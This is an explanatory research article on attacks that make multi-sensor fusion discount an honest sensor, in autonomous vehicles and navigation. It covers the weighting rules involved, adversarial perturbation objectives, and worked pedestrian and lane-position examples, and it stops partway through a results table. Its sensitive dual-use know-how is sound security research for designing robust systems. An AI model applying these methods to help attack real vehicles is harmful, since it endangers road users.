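# Attacks that make an honest sensor look unreliable so that multi-sensor fusion discounts it

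## How does a fusion system decide how much to trust each sensor?

Sensor fusion combines data from several sources into one estimate or decision. A self-driving car may combine data from cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A navigation unit may combine satellite positions with motion-sensor readings, and a diagnostic program may combine two kinds of brain scan. The data from each source is called a *stream*, or modality.

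Engineers combine sensor streams because each can fill gaps in the others. Cameras record colour and texture but give poor depth, while LiDAR gives precise distances but only at scattered points. A second stream can also settle a question that more data from the first would not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two classes of object that overlap on one measured feature, so no classifier can tell them apart inside the overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes.

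Fusing a bad stream with a good one can give worse results than using the good one alone. In *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026), camera failures push a camera-LiDAR system below the performance of LiDAR alone. Fixing each stream's *fusion weight*, its share of influence on the result, helps little because the better stream changes from case to case. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one patient for whom a magnetic resonance image is enough and another who needs a positron emission tomography scan. Many designs therefore compute new weights for each input. *Uncertainty-aware fusion* lowers a stream's weight when the stream's estimated uncertainty rises.

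An attacker can exploit this precaution. Suppose that a car's camera branch correctly outputs "pedestrian". The camera is then an *honest stream*, meaning that its content supports the correct answer. If a small disturbance to the image raises the camera's estimated uncertainty, the fusion rule shifts influence to the other sensors, even though the camera branch still outputs "pedestrian". *Suppression* is an attack that lowers the fusion weight of an honest stream, and in its strict form the stream's predicted label does not change. The more familiar attack, *direct corruption*, makes a stream's output false. Few researchers have tried suppression on a complete fusion system, so assessing the threat depends heavily on the details of how the system computes its weights.

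### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the right model, and more information can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

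Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty occur in computer vision. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) point out that a photograph of a featureless wall gives a model almost no information about depth, an aleatoric uncertainty that more training photographs will not reduce. An object unlike anything in the training set creates epistemic uncertainty, which they warn an aleatoric estimate alone cannot identify. A fusion designer has reason to discount a stream in either situation, so an attacker could try to imitate either one.

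*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine learning needs more than two concepts to describe uncertainty, and that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently.

### Putting a number on it

The cheapest estimate comes free with an ordinary classifier. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns raw scores fₖ into probabilities:

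pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The largest softmax probability serves as the model's confidence. Entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, summarizes all the class probabilities in one number, which is zero when a single class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. Softmax confidence can be high even when the answer is wrong. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) rotated a handwritten "1" in steps. A standard network classified it as a "2" between 60 and 100 degrees and as a "5" between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high probability for the wrong digit.

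Another approach is to combine the predictions of several models. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains a handful of networks, five by default, from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. A substitute that takes less computation uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets dropout probabilistically, under which one can leave it on after training, run the same input many times, and treat the spread of the outputs as model uncertainty.

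A system that has several predictions for one input can use entropy to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which measures how much the predictions disagree, is the epistemic part. If every network in an ensemble outputs 50% pedestrian and 50% cyclist, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the networks assign 100% to pedestrian and the other half assign 100% to cyclist, the averaged prediction is still 50/50, but all the uncertainty is epistemic.

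For quantities such as distance, Kendall and Gal have the network output a variance σ² next to its estimate ŷ, and train it on the loss

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the true value. A large σ² shrinks the penalty for an error, while the logarithm makes a large σ² costly in itself. The network thus learns to give high variance to inputs on which it tends to be wrong, and nobody has to label the training data with uncertainties. Kendall and Gal describe this as a way for the model to learn to ignore data during training. Uncertainty-aware fusion extends the same habit to live operation.

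Sensoy and colleagues' *evidential* networks replace the softmax with a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of n classes. The belief in class k is bₖ = eₖ/S and the uncertainty is u = n/S, where S = Σ(eₖ + 1), so the beliefs and the uncertainty add up to one. In their example with ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give S = 50, a belief of 0.8 in that class and an uncertainty of 0.2. With no evidence for any class, u = 1, which represents complete uncertainty.

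Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested eighteen uncertainty estimation methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods that allow the entropy split, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.78 or more, which suggests that the methods separate the two poorly. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, reached a milder conclusion. They built regression tasks in which the true uncertainties are known, and found that these are themselves correlated, at about 0.42 when variance defines the epistemic part. On these tasks, most methods' estimates were only slightly more correlated than the true values, and those from ensembles were slightly less correlated.

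Evidential networks ranked near last at tracking the true uncertainty in Wizgall and colleagues' tests on tabular data, but Mucsányi and colleagues found them unusually good at predicting which image classifications were wrong. So a fusion designer cannot assume that one estimator is best for every task. Where the two estimates move together, a disturbance that resembles plain noise may also raise the epistemic estimate. This is an inference from ordinary data, and how large the disturbance would have to be remains unknown.

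### Inverse variance and the Kalman filter

The oldest weighting rule applies when each stream i delivers a number, such as a position, together with a standard deviation sᵢ for its error. The weight is

wᵢ = (1/sᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/sⱼ²)

and the fused estimate is the weighted average. For two sensors with errors of 1 metre and 2 metres the weights come to 0.8 and 0.2, and the error of the fused estimate falls to about 0.9 metres, less than that of either sensor. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, no other weighted average has a smaller variance. This guarantee holds only if the sᵢ are right, and nothing in the formula checks them.

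The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and which navigation equipment still uses widely, applies the same rule over time. It keeps a running estimate x of, say, position, with variance P. Between measurements it moves x forward according to a model of the motion and increases P, since the motion model is imperfect. When a measurement z with noise variance R arrives, the filter computes the gain

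K = P / (P + R)

and replaces x with x + K(z − x) and P with (1 − K)P. The gain is just the inverse-variance weight of the new measurement against the prediction.

An attacker can suppress a stream under this rule by raising its stated variance, sᵢ² or R, or, because the weights add up to one, by lowering the stated variance of a competing source. Disturbing the signal can change R if R comes from a receiver's own quality report or a neural network's variance output, but not if an engineer fixed it at the factory.

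### Dempster's rule

Trusted Multi-View Classification, the method of Han and colleagues, fuses opinions instead of measurements. An evidential network for each stream produces beliefs and an uncertainty mass, and a formula from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence merges them. Write aₖ and u for the beliefs and uncertainty of one stream, and bₖ and v for those of another. The fused belief in class k is

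(aₖbₖ + aₖv + bₖu) / (1 − C)

and the fused uncertainty is uv / (1 − C). Here C is the conflict, the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ in which i and j are different classes. The rule throws the conflict away and rescales what is left.

This formula has no explicit weights, but the uncertainty masses act as weights because each stream's belief is multiplied by the *other* stream's uncertainty. For example, a camera might have belief 0.8 in a pedestrian and uncertainty 0.2, while a LiDAR has belief 0.3 in an empty road and uncertainty 0.7. The conflict is 0.24, and the fused result is 0.74 for the pedestrian, 0.08 for the empty road and 0.18 uncertain, so the camera almost entirely determines the outcome. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the method, says it is meant to let a confident stream mainly determine the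 outcome when the other is uncertain.

The number to move is therefore the total evidence. Less evidence means a larger u, and at u = 1 the fused opinion is exactly the other stream's opinion. The attacker need not change which class is ahead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, prove the relevant fact. Multiply every class's evidence by the same factor t, and the uncertainty becomes

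u = n / (n + tE)

where E is the total evidence before the scaling. As t shrinks, u climbs towards one while the ratios between the classes stay as they were. Zhang and colleagues had no attacker in mind. Their complaint is that separately trained branches produce evidence on different scales, so that merely making one branch deeper can change its apparent uncertainty on identical input. But the theorem also describes strict suppression at the level of the network's outputs. It does not establish that anyone can find a small change to an image that scales the evidence down in this way.

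### A learned gate

A third option is to let another neural network set the weights. This *gating network*, or router, takes in features of all the streams and gives each stream a score rᵢ, which a softmax turns into a weight:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour the highest score. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a gate because raw uncertainties from a camera and a LiDAR are not comparable. The camera's uncertainties describe flat boxes in an image, the LiDAR's describe boxes in space, and the values differ by orders of magnitude. The method estimates uncertainties with dropout, rescales them, and passes them with the detections through a small network for each sensor and then through the gate, which adjusts the confidence of each detection.

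Zhang and colleagues weight the branches with a router instead of each branch's own uncertainty. Across six datasets, this improved average accuracy by 0.91 points over the best variant with local uncertainty weights. However, the router learned which branches are accurate overall much better than which one is correct on a given input. Its average weight for a branch correlated at 0.78 with that branch's overall accuracy, but the correlation between weight and correctness on individual inputs was only 0.18.

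Here an attacker has to lower the honest stream's score rᵢ relative to the others. Because the gate takes all the streams as input, changing any of them might have this effect, including one the attacker already controls. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a stream can also lose influence even if its weight stays the same, because the system multiplies the weight by the stream's evidence before summing the results.

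### A hard cut-off

The bluntest rule gives a stream a weight of one or zero. Lou and colleagues describe an earlier system for recognising activities from sound and video that averages only the predictions whose uncertainty falls below a threshold. The test may instead use an *out-of-distribution (OOD) score*, a number that indicates how unlike the training data an input appears to be. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

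D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the network's internal description of the input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such descriptions in the training data. The system drops the stream if D² exceeds a threshold. An attacker only has to push the score over the line, and any disturbance that stops short of it achieves nothing.

The kinds of input that push an out-of-distribution (OOD) score over its threshold vary a great deal. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines, then used the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. One of their best models scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After they matched the red and white samples for distance from the training data, the same model scored 0.53, although the reds still had unusual combinations of features. Similarly, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis method led at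 the level of image corruption it was trained for but lost its advantage one level up. An attack that pushes one OOD score over its threshold may therefore leave another unchanged.

Navigation systems use a *disagreement gate*, which rejects a measurement that lies too far from what the other sources predict. In a Kalman filter with one variable, the test compares

(z − x)² / (P + R)

with a threshold, for instance 3.84 if the designer accepts the loss of one good measurement in twenty. The attacker can enlarge the gap between measurement and prediction from either side, by disturbing z or by dragging x away from the truth. Shrinking P also tightens the gate. Raising R has a curious double effect: it lowers the honest sensor's gain, but it also widens the gate, so the sensor becomes harder to reject outright. Someone who wants a sensor gone altogether and someone who wants it merely faint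 would push R in opposite directions.

### Two systems from 2026

Current research systems mix these rules. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, a camera-LiDAR detector from Qualcomm, divide the area around the car into half-metre cells and compute in each cell

(g·C/s² + (1 − g)·L/t²) / (g/s² + (1 − g)/t²)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. C and L are the camera and LiDAR features, s² and t² are variances that the network predicts for each, and g is a learned gate between zero and one. The gate's inputs include the density of LiDAR points, occlusion, the distance from the car and how well the camera views agree. To silence the camera an attacker could raise s², lower t² or lower g. And the attacker would not need to do so across the whole scene, since the weights that matter for one pedestrian are those of a few cells.

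UP-Fuse, by Mohan and colleagues, can reduce the weight of its camera but not of its LiDAR. During training, the researchers feed the image network an original photograph and, most of the time, a degraded copy, with altered brightness or contrast, missing camera input, or the colour statistics of another dataset. They measure the distance d between the network's internal features for the two images, and train a small network to predict d from the degraded copy alone. In operation, the system multiplies the camera features by exp(−d) and adds the result to the unscaled LiDAR features. To make the system discount the camera, an attacker has to make the camera's features look like those of a badly degraded image.

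*CRUISE* (2026) weights camera, LiDAR and radar by an uncertainty score between zero and one. *RAF* (2026) criticises earlier designs for learning their weights only from the final detection error. It instead trains a map of camera reliability directly, so that the system can suppress regions that bad weather has corrupted.

### Adversarial perturbations

The tool for moving any of these numbers on purpose is the *adversarial perturbation*, a small deliberate change to an input that has a large effect on a model's output. In the classic case the output is the label. The fast gradient sign method, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use to make training examples, replaces an input x with

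x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Keeping ε small makes the change hard to notice; the default is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. For strict suppression, the attacker instead looks for a change of at most ε per pixel that lowers the stream's fusion weight as far as possible without changing the stream's predicted label.

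The difficulty of the search depends on the attacker's access to the model. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or build a perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Narayanan and colleagues describe their fusion framework as fully differentiable, so a white-box attacker could in principle follow the gradient from the camera's weight in a single cell back to the pixels. A black-box attacker would normally see only the final detections and would have to guess from them whether the camera's weight had dropped.

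## When does discounting an honest sensor change the decision?

Discounting an honest sensor changes the decision only if the remaining sensors cannot support the correct decision on their own. If a car's camera and radar both detect a pedestrian, for example, an attack that shifts weight from the camera to the radar does no harm as long as the radar's detection is enough to make the car brake.

### What counts as suppression

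Let xᵢ be the data from an honest stream, fᵢ the label that the stream's own classifier assigns, and wᵢ the stream's fusion weight. In the strict form of suppression, the attacker looks for a disturbance δ that

minimizes wᵢ(xᵢ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and fᵢ(xᵢ + δ) = fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here ε again limits the size of the disturbance. For a stream that reports a number, such as a position, the number has to stay within its ordinary noise while its reported uncertainty grows.

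The loose form has no requirement on the label. The attacker degrades the stream, for instance by blurring the camera image, and the system discounts that stream. This takes less skill, but it makes experiments harder to interpret, because a worse final result may come from the stream's reduced weight or from the damage to the image itself.

Strict suppression also requires the stream to produce its own prediction. In Trusted Multi-View Classification it does, because every stream has a separate classifier. UP-Fuse adds camera features to LiDAR features before it detects anything, so there is no camera label to preserve. To test for strict suppression there, a researcher would have to attach an extra output to the camera branch or blank out the LiDAR and see what the system still detects, and the two tests may give different results.

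Direct corruption has a different objective. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define an attack on one stream as the disturbance that

maximizes L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the whole fusion system, x₋ᵢ the untouched streams, y the correct answer and L the error. Nothing in this objective refers to weights or to the stream's own label. A search for the largest error could in principle arrive at suppression, if that happened to be the easiest route. What Yang and colleagues observed was closer to the opposite, since a single disturbed stream could outweigh two clean ones.

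*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a network that settles on a weighted average, where an attacker can add an error to a sensor's measurement or replace the sensor's weight. The paper calls both "data falsification", but only replacing the weight is suppression.

Suppressed and corrupted streams also look different to the fusion system. According to *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024), which deals with accidental faults, a noisy stream shows high uncertainty, so the fusion rule can discount it. A misaligned stream, such as a picture paired with the wrong text, contradicts the others with low uncertainty, so it is hard to judge which stream is at fault. A suppressed camera resembles the noisy stream, and a skillfully corrupted camera resembles the misaligned one.

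Fusion can also discount an honest sensor because an attacker has raised confidence in false data from other sensors. In the scenario of *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), an infrared laser projects a pattern for the camera while a second device injects a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR, so both sensors support a phantom object with high confidence. If the car also has an honest radar, the radar may lose influence, but only as a side effect.

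An attacker can also disable a sensor completely. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, did this to a LiDAR by planting malware in it, with the manufacturer's help, and triggering the malware with a flash of coded light. Another of their attacks, which they call "suppression", deletes the laser returns from an obstacle. This is direct corruption in the terminology used here, because the LiDAR then outputs free space where the obstacle stands.

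### The attacker's goal, access and limits

The attacker's final aim is to change what the vehicle does. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, divide the goals of sensor attacks into denial of service, spoofing and snooping. Suppression fits none of these well. The sensor is still available and its measurement is still correct, but the fusion rule gives that measurement too little weight.

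Most of the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed assume an attacker who cannot touch the victim's sensor but has learned something about it from an identical device or from its documentation. The attacker uses ordinary signal generators, speakers, antennas and laser emitters, and judges success from outside by watching indicator lights or the system's behavior.

Such feedback does not show whether the fusion rule discounted the camera or the camera missed the pedestrian. The difference does not matter to an attacker who cares only about what the car does, but researchers and designers need to know whether to repair the camera's classifier or the fusion rule.

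Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* that tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so an attack that hides an object has to succeed over many consecutive frames. An attack that makes fusion discount an honest sensor should have to last as well, because a camera that loses its weight for a single frame can recover it in the next, a fraction of a second later.

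The attacker also cannot assume that the sensor's weight will fall. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) reports results on two clinical datasets. On one, the learned weight for laboratory results fell sharply when the researchers corrupted them in ways the system had not seen in training. But severe corruption of heart recordings produced a failure case, and on the other dataset the weights barely moved.

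### Where the wrong answer comes from

Suppression removes correct evidence without adding evidence for any other answer. We can prove the consequences for several common fusion rules.

A weighted average of positions lies between the lowest and highest measurements, whatever the weights are. So if every sensor is within 10 centimetres of the truth, the fused position is too, however the sensors are reweighted. Similarly, if every stream gives "pedestrian" the highest probability, so does any weighted average of them.

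Dempster's rule needs a line of algebra. In the same symbols as before, the numerator of the fused belief in class k is

aₖbₖ + aₖv + bₖu = (aₖ + u)(bₖ + v) − uv

The term uv is the same for every class, so the class with the largest product (aₖ + u)(bₖ + v) ranks first after fusion. If both streams rank "pedestrian" first, both factors are largest for "pedestrian", so it also ranks first after fusion. This holds however far the attacker raises the camera's uncertainty, as long as the camera still ranks "pedestrian" first.

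A wrong decision therefore requires something wrong with the streams that remain. There are three ways for this to happen.

- A remaining stream may be wrong by nature. Satellite positioning, for example, suffers when signals reach the receiver by several paths, as Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, note.
- It may be weak in the conditions, or may never carry the necessary information. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), which describes how pulses of light can corrupt a car's camera, notes that radar and LiDAR may still preserve evidence of a pedestrian. They may not recover the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign.
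- The attacker may have corrupted it too, in which case suppression is only half of the attack.

An attacker who relies on natural weakness needs no extra equipment but has to wait for the weakness or find a place where it occurs. The attacker can control the timing by corrupting a second stream, which requires a second attack.

The proofs above cover rules that combine finished answers and then choose the highest-ranked one. They do not cover systems such as UP-Fuse, which merge internal features and pass the result through further network layers. Such a network might give a wrong answer for an unfamiliar mixture of features even though each stream would have been right alone. The proofs also do not cover decisions that depend on a threshold. A car that brakes only when the fused belief that a pedestrian is present exceeds a fixed value may fail to brake if discounting lowers the belief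 below that value, even if "pedestrian" is still the highest-ranked answer.

For discounting to change the decision, the honest sensor must also have influenced the fusion result before the attack. In one of Hallyburton and Pajic's tests, an autonomous vehicle drove into a traffic barrel after the malware deleted the barrel from the LiDAR data, even though an untouched camera was observing the same scene. Hallyburton and Pajic did not inspect the fusion software, but they take the crash as a sign that it relies heavily on LiDAR for nearby obstacles. If so, suppressing the camera on that vehicle would have achieved little.

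### Example: a position on the road

Suppose that a car is at 0 metres, measured across its lane. The LiDAR gives the correct position, 0 metres, with a stated standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The GPS is off by 1 metre and has a stated standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Under inverse-variance weighting the GPS gets a weight of

(1/0.3²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.3²) = 0.1

and the fused position is wrong by 0.1 metres. A disagreement gate would do better still. The two sensors are 1 metre apart, and the standard deviation to expect for their difference is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32 metres. The disagreement is thus 3.2 standard deviations. A gate that rejects any GPS position more than 3 standard deviations from the LiDAR would discard this one, leaving no error at all.

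Now the attacker raises the LiDAR's stated standard deviation to 0.6 metres without moving its position. The GPS weight rises to 0.8 and the fused error to 0.8 metres. The same change also stops the gate from rejecting the faulty GPS reading. The standard deviation of the difference between the sensors has grown to √(0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.67 metres, so the same 1-metre gap is only 1.5 standard deviations.

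The gate starts accepting the GPS long before the weights have shifted much. A stated standard deviation of just under 0.15 metres is enough to bring the disagreement down to 3. The GPS then has a weight of only 0.19, but the error jumps from zero to 0.19 metres because the system was previously ignoring the GPS.

The fused estimate also understates its error. In the suppressed case, its reported standard deviation is 0.27 metres, about a third of the true error. Any later part of the software that relies on this figure will also underestimate the error.

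An error of 0.8 metres would not quite take a car off a local road. Shen and colleagues calculate, from common widths of cars and lanes, that a car leaves the pavement after drifting 0.895 metres to the side on a local road and 1.945 metres on a highway. The attacker in this example could reach 0.895 metres by raising the LiDAR's stated standard deviation to about 0.88 metres. No value would reach 1.945 metres, because the GPS is off by only 1 metre and the average cannot be off by more than that.

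Shen and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested Baidu's positioning software on synthetic driving data. As they raised the LiDAR's stated uncertainty, the deviation that GPS spoofing could cause increased and then levelled off. A real spoofer can raise that limit by moving the false GPS position further out, as attacks on localisation do.

If the GPS had only its ordinary noise and no bias, the same suppression would be a minor problem. Even if the fusion discounted the LiDAR completely, the typical error would rise from about 0.09 metres to the GPS's own 0.3 metres.

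### Example: a pedestrian

The next example uses Dempster's rule and two classes, "pedestrian" and "clear road". A pedestrian is present. Each triple in the table gives the belief in a pedestrian, the belief in a clear road, and the uncertainty.

| Camera | Radar | Fused result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 (wrong) | 0.69, 0.24, 0.07 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 (suppressed) | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 (wrong) | 0.19, 0.49, 0.31 |
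| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 (correct) | 0.89, 0.07, 0.05 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 (suppressed) | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 (correct) | 0.57, 0.13, 0.30 |

With the camera undisturbed, the system detects the pedestrian even though the radar data favours a clear road. After the attacker suppresses the camera, the fused result assigns 0.49 to a clear road and 0.19 to a pedestrian. The camera's output still supports "pedestrian" by two to one, so this is suppression in the strict form.

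In the product formula, each sensor contributes the ratio of its "pedestrian" factor to its "clear road" factor, and the decision is "pedestrian" when the product of these ratios is above 1. The ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for the undisturbed camera and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the wrong radar, so the product is 2.5. Suppression cuts the camera's ratio to 0.9/0.8 = 1.13. This still favors "pedestrian", but the product falls to 0.63 and the decision changes to "clear road".

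The camera needs a ratio above 1.8 against this radar. If the attacker shrinks the evidence for both classes in proportion, the ratio falls below 1.8 when the camera's uncertainty passes 0.46. To do this, the attacker has to remove about 87% of the evidence the camera's network produced.

The last two rows are a control in which the radar is correct, though its output is no more certain than before. The same suppression of the camera lowers the belief in a pedestrian from 0.89 to 0.57, but "pedestrian" remains far ahead. The car would still brake if it acts on the class with the higher belief, but not if it brakes only when that belief is above 0.6.

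Han and colleagues prove two properties of Dempster's rule that are less reassuring when there is an attacker. One is that adding a very uncertain stream to a good one can do only limited damage. This protects the system when the uncertain stream is the bad one, but in the second row of the table the uncertain stream is the good one, so the same property keeps the result close to the mistaken radar's.

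Han and colleagues also prove that adding a stream never raises the fused uncertainty. In the second row, the suppressed camera does not prevent the mistake, but including it makes the system look more certain, with a fused uncertainty of 0.31 compared with 0.4 for the radar alone.

### Three outcomes

If suppressing an honest sensor changes the fusion output, the result can be a wrong decision, lower accuracy, or an unnecessary fallback or stop. Wrong decisions, such as continuing to drive towards a pedestrian, are the most dangerous but also require the most demanding conditions.

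Accuracy can fall whenever the system discounts a sensor that is better than the remaining ones. The results in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggest how large the loss can be, although the paper covers degradation in general and its attacks were not designed to lower fusion weights. The attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters and disturbs one sensor at a time. Zhou and colleagues simulated eight such attacks on the camera and three on the radar, using recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset, and tested them against five fusion models.

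The weakest vertical motion blur tested reduced the detection score of a model called RADIANT from 0.363 to 0.290, where 1 is perfect, and the strongest reduced it to 0.272. In the radar tests, deleting 70% of the radar points reduced RADIANT's score only from 0.380 to 0.370.

Zhou and colleagues explain that the models depend mainly on the camera's dense images, because the radar data are sparse. In many detectors, the camera first proposes the objects, and the system then keeps only the radar measurements that match a proposal. The radar in such a design cannot replace a discounted camera, because the system discards even a good radar return from the pedestrian if no camera proposal matches it.

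RADIANT's score fell to between 0.270 and 0.272 under the strongest setting of seven of the eight camera attacks, which looks like a floor. The researchers altered only the front camera's images, and the nuScenes cars carry six cameras, so the floor may be the score that remains when the front view contributes almost nothing. If so, blurring all six views would probably lower the score much further.

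One of the three distance-estimation models combines radar and image features with a gated module, but the gate did not protect it either. Under the strongest Gaussian blur, its average error rose to about five times its normal value, while the errors of the other two distance models roughly doubled. Zhou and colleagues measured the damage by accuracy, so their results don't show whether the gate suppressed the blurred image and the radar was inadequate on its own, or the gate kept using the image.

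Discounting an honest sensor can trigger a needless fallback even if all the other sensors are correct, provided that the system will not continue without the discounted one. Hallyburton and Pajic caused such a fallback by forcing a vehicle's LiDAR into an error state. The vehicle was driving through an open scene when the LiDAR stopped sending data, and it made an emergency stop although the camera image showed nothing in the way. The event was indistinguishable from an ordinary sensor fault without a detailed forensic inspection.

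That experiment silenced the sensor. Suppression could plausibly have the same effect on a vehicle that treats high uncertainty like a missing sensor, but this is an inference from how such a rule works. In the pedestrian example, a car that stops whenever the fused uncertainty exceeds 0.25 stops in the second row of the table and avoids the collision. But it also stops in the fourth row, so an attacker could use the rule to halt the car on an empty road.

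There is almost no evidence on which outcome is most common. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which only four had been tested against a system with sensor fusion. An attack that removes an object from the LiDAR data may not change the decision if the camera still detects the object. Suppression may also leave the decision unchanged, so a measured drop in a camera's weight does not show that the car would have behaved differently.

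## Can an input be made to look uncertain or out of distribution while its label stays the same?

Yes, an attacker can do this to a single model. Changing each pixel by about one brightness level can leave an image classifier less confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, without changing any label. Researchers have also made familiar images look out of distribution to a detector. None of these experiments included a second sensor or measured a fusion weight, so they show that an attacker can change the kind of number a fusion rule relies on, but not that the rule would then discount the sensor.

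### Closing the gap between two classes

An *underconfidence attack* lowers a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma (2024) tested such attacks on convolutional and attention-based networks and badly distorted their confidence with a small number of queries.

The usual version of the attack shrinks the gap between the top class and the runner-up. Let m be the class that the model ranks first on the undisturbed input x, pₘ its probability, and r the highest probability among the other classes. The attacker looks for a disturbance δ that

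minimizes pₘ(x + δ) − r(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and m still ranking first

An attacker with full access to the model computes how each pixel affects the gap, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that narrows it, and checks whether the label has changed. If it has, the attacker undoes the shift and tries a smaller one.

Suppose a camera's classifier labels each image "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "clear road", and the image shows a pedestrian. The table lists the classes in that order.

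| | Raw scores | Probabilities | Gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| After the attack | 2.1, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The label is still "pedestrian", but the confidence has halved and the entropy has more than tripled. The highest possible entropy for three classes is 1.10 nats.

A small gap does not guarantee high uncertainty on every measure. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Confidence Trap* that the gap objective does not push the probabilities of all classes towards equality. A tie at 0.5 between two classes can satisfy it. In a model with 1,000 classes, such a tie has an entropy of 0.69 nats out of a possible 6.9, so a fusion rule that uses entropy might barely discount the sensor. Dang and colleagues instead minimize the divergence from a uniform distribution, which is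 equivalent to maximizing the entropy.

The gap objective is an even worse fit for the evidential networks behind Trusted Multi-View Classification. If a three-class network assigns 40 units of evidence to "pedestrian" and none to the other classes, its uncertainty is 3/43, or 0.07. An attacker who added 39 units for "cyclist" would nearly close the gap but lower the uncertainty to 3/82, or 0.04. The attacker has to reduce the total evidence to raise the uncertainty.

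A near tie can also change a fused decision when the weights are fixed. Suppose the system averages the camera's probabilities with those of a radar that wrongly gives 0.3 to "pedestrian" and 0.6 to "cyclist". Before the attack, "pedestrian" wins by 0.62 to 0.32. After it, "cyclist" wins by 0.51 to 0.39, although the camera's weight is still one half. Tests of suppression therefore have to record the weights as well as the decisions.

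### Attacks on image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked four sources of uncertainty estimates: the softmax confidence of a single network, deep ensembles, dropout, and SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that decides whether to answer. Their attack lowers the model's confidence when its answer is correct and raises it when the answer is wrong. It changes every pixel by an amount ε in a single step. If this changes the label, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times.

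They measured the damage by keeping only the model's most confident answers, computing the error rate among them, and averaging this rate over all cut-offs. A good uncertainty estimate makes the average low, because most wrong answers are among those dropped. For a model with overall error rate q, the worst possible average is q(1 + ln(1/q)), which occurs when the model is more confident in every wrong answer than in any correct one. The table shows results for white-box attacks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the dropout rows, the attack targeted the ordinary softmax confidence with dropout switched off.

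| Uncertainty estimate | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
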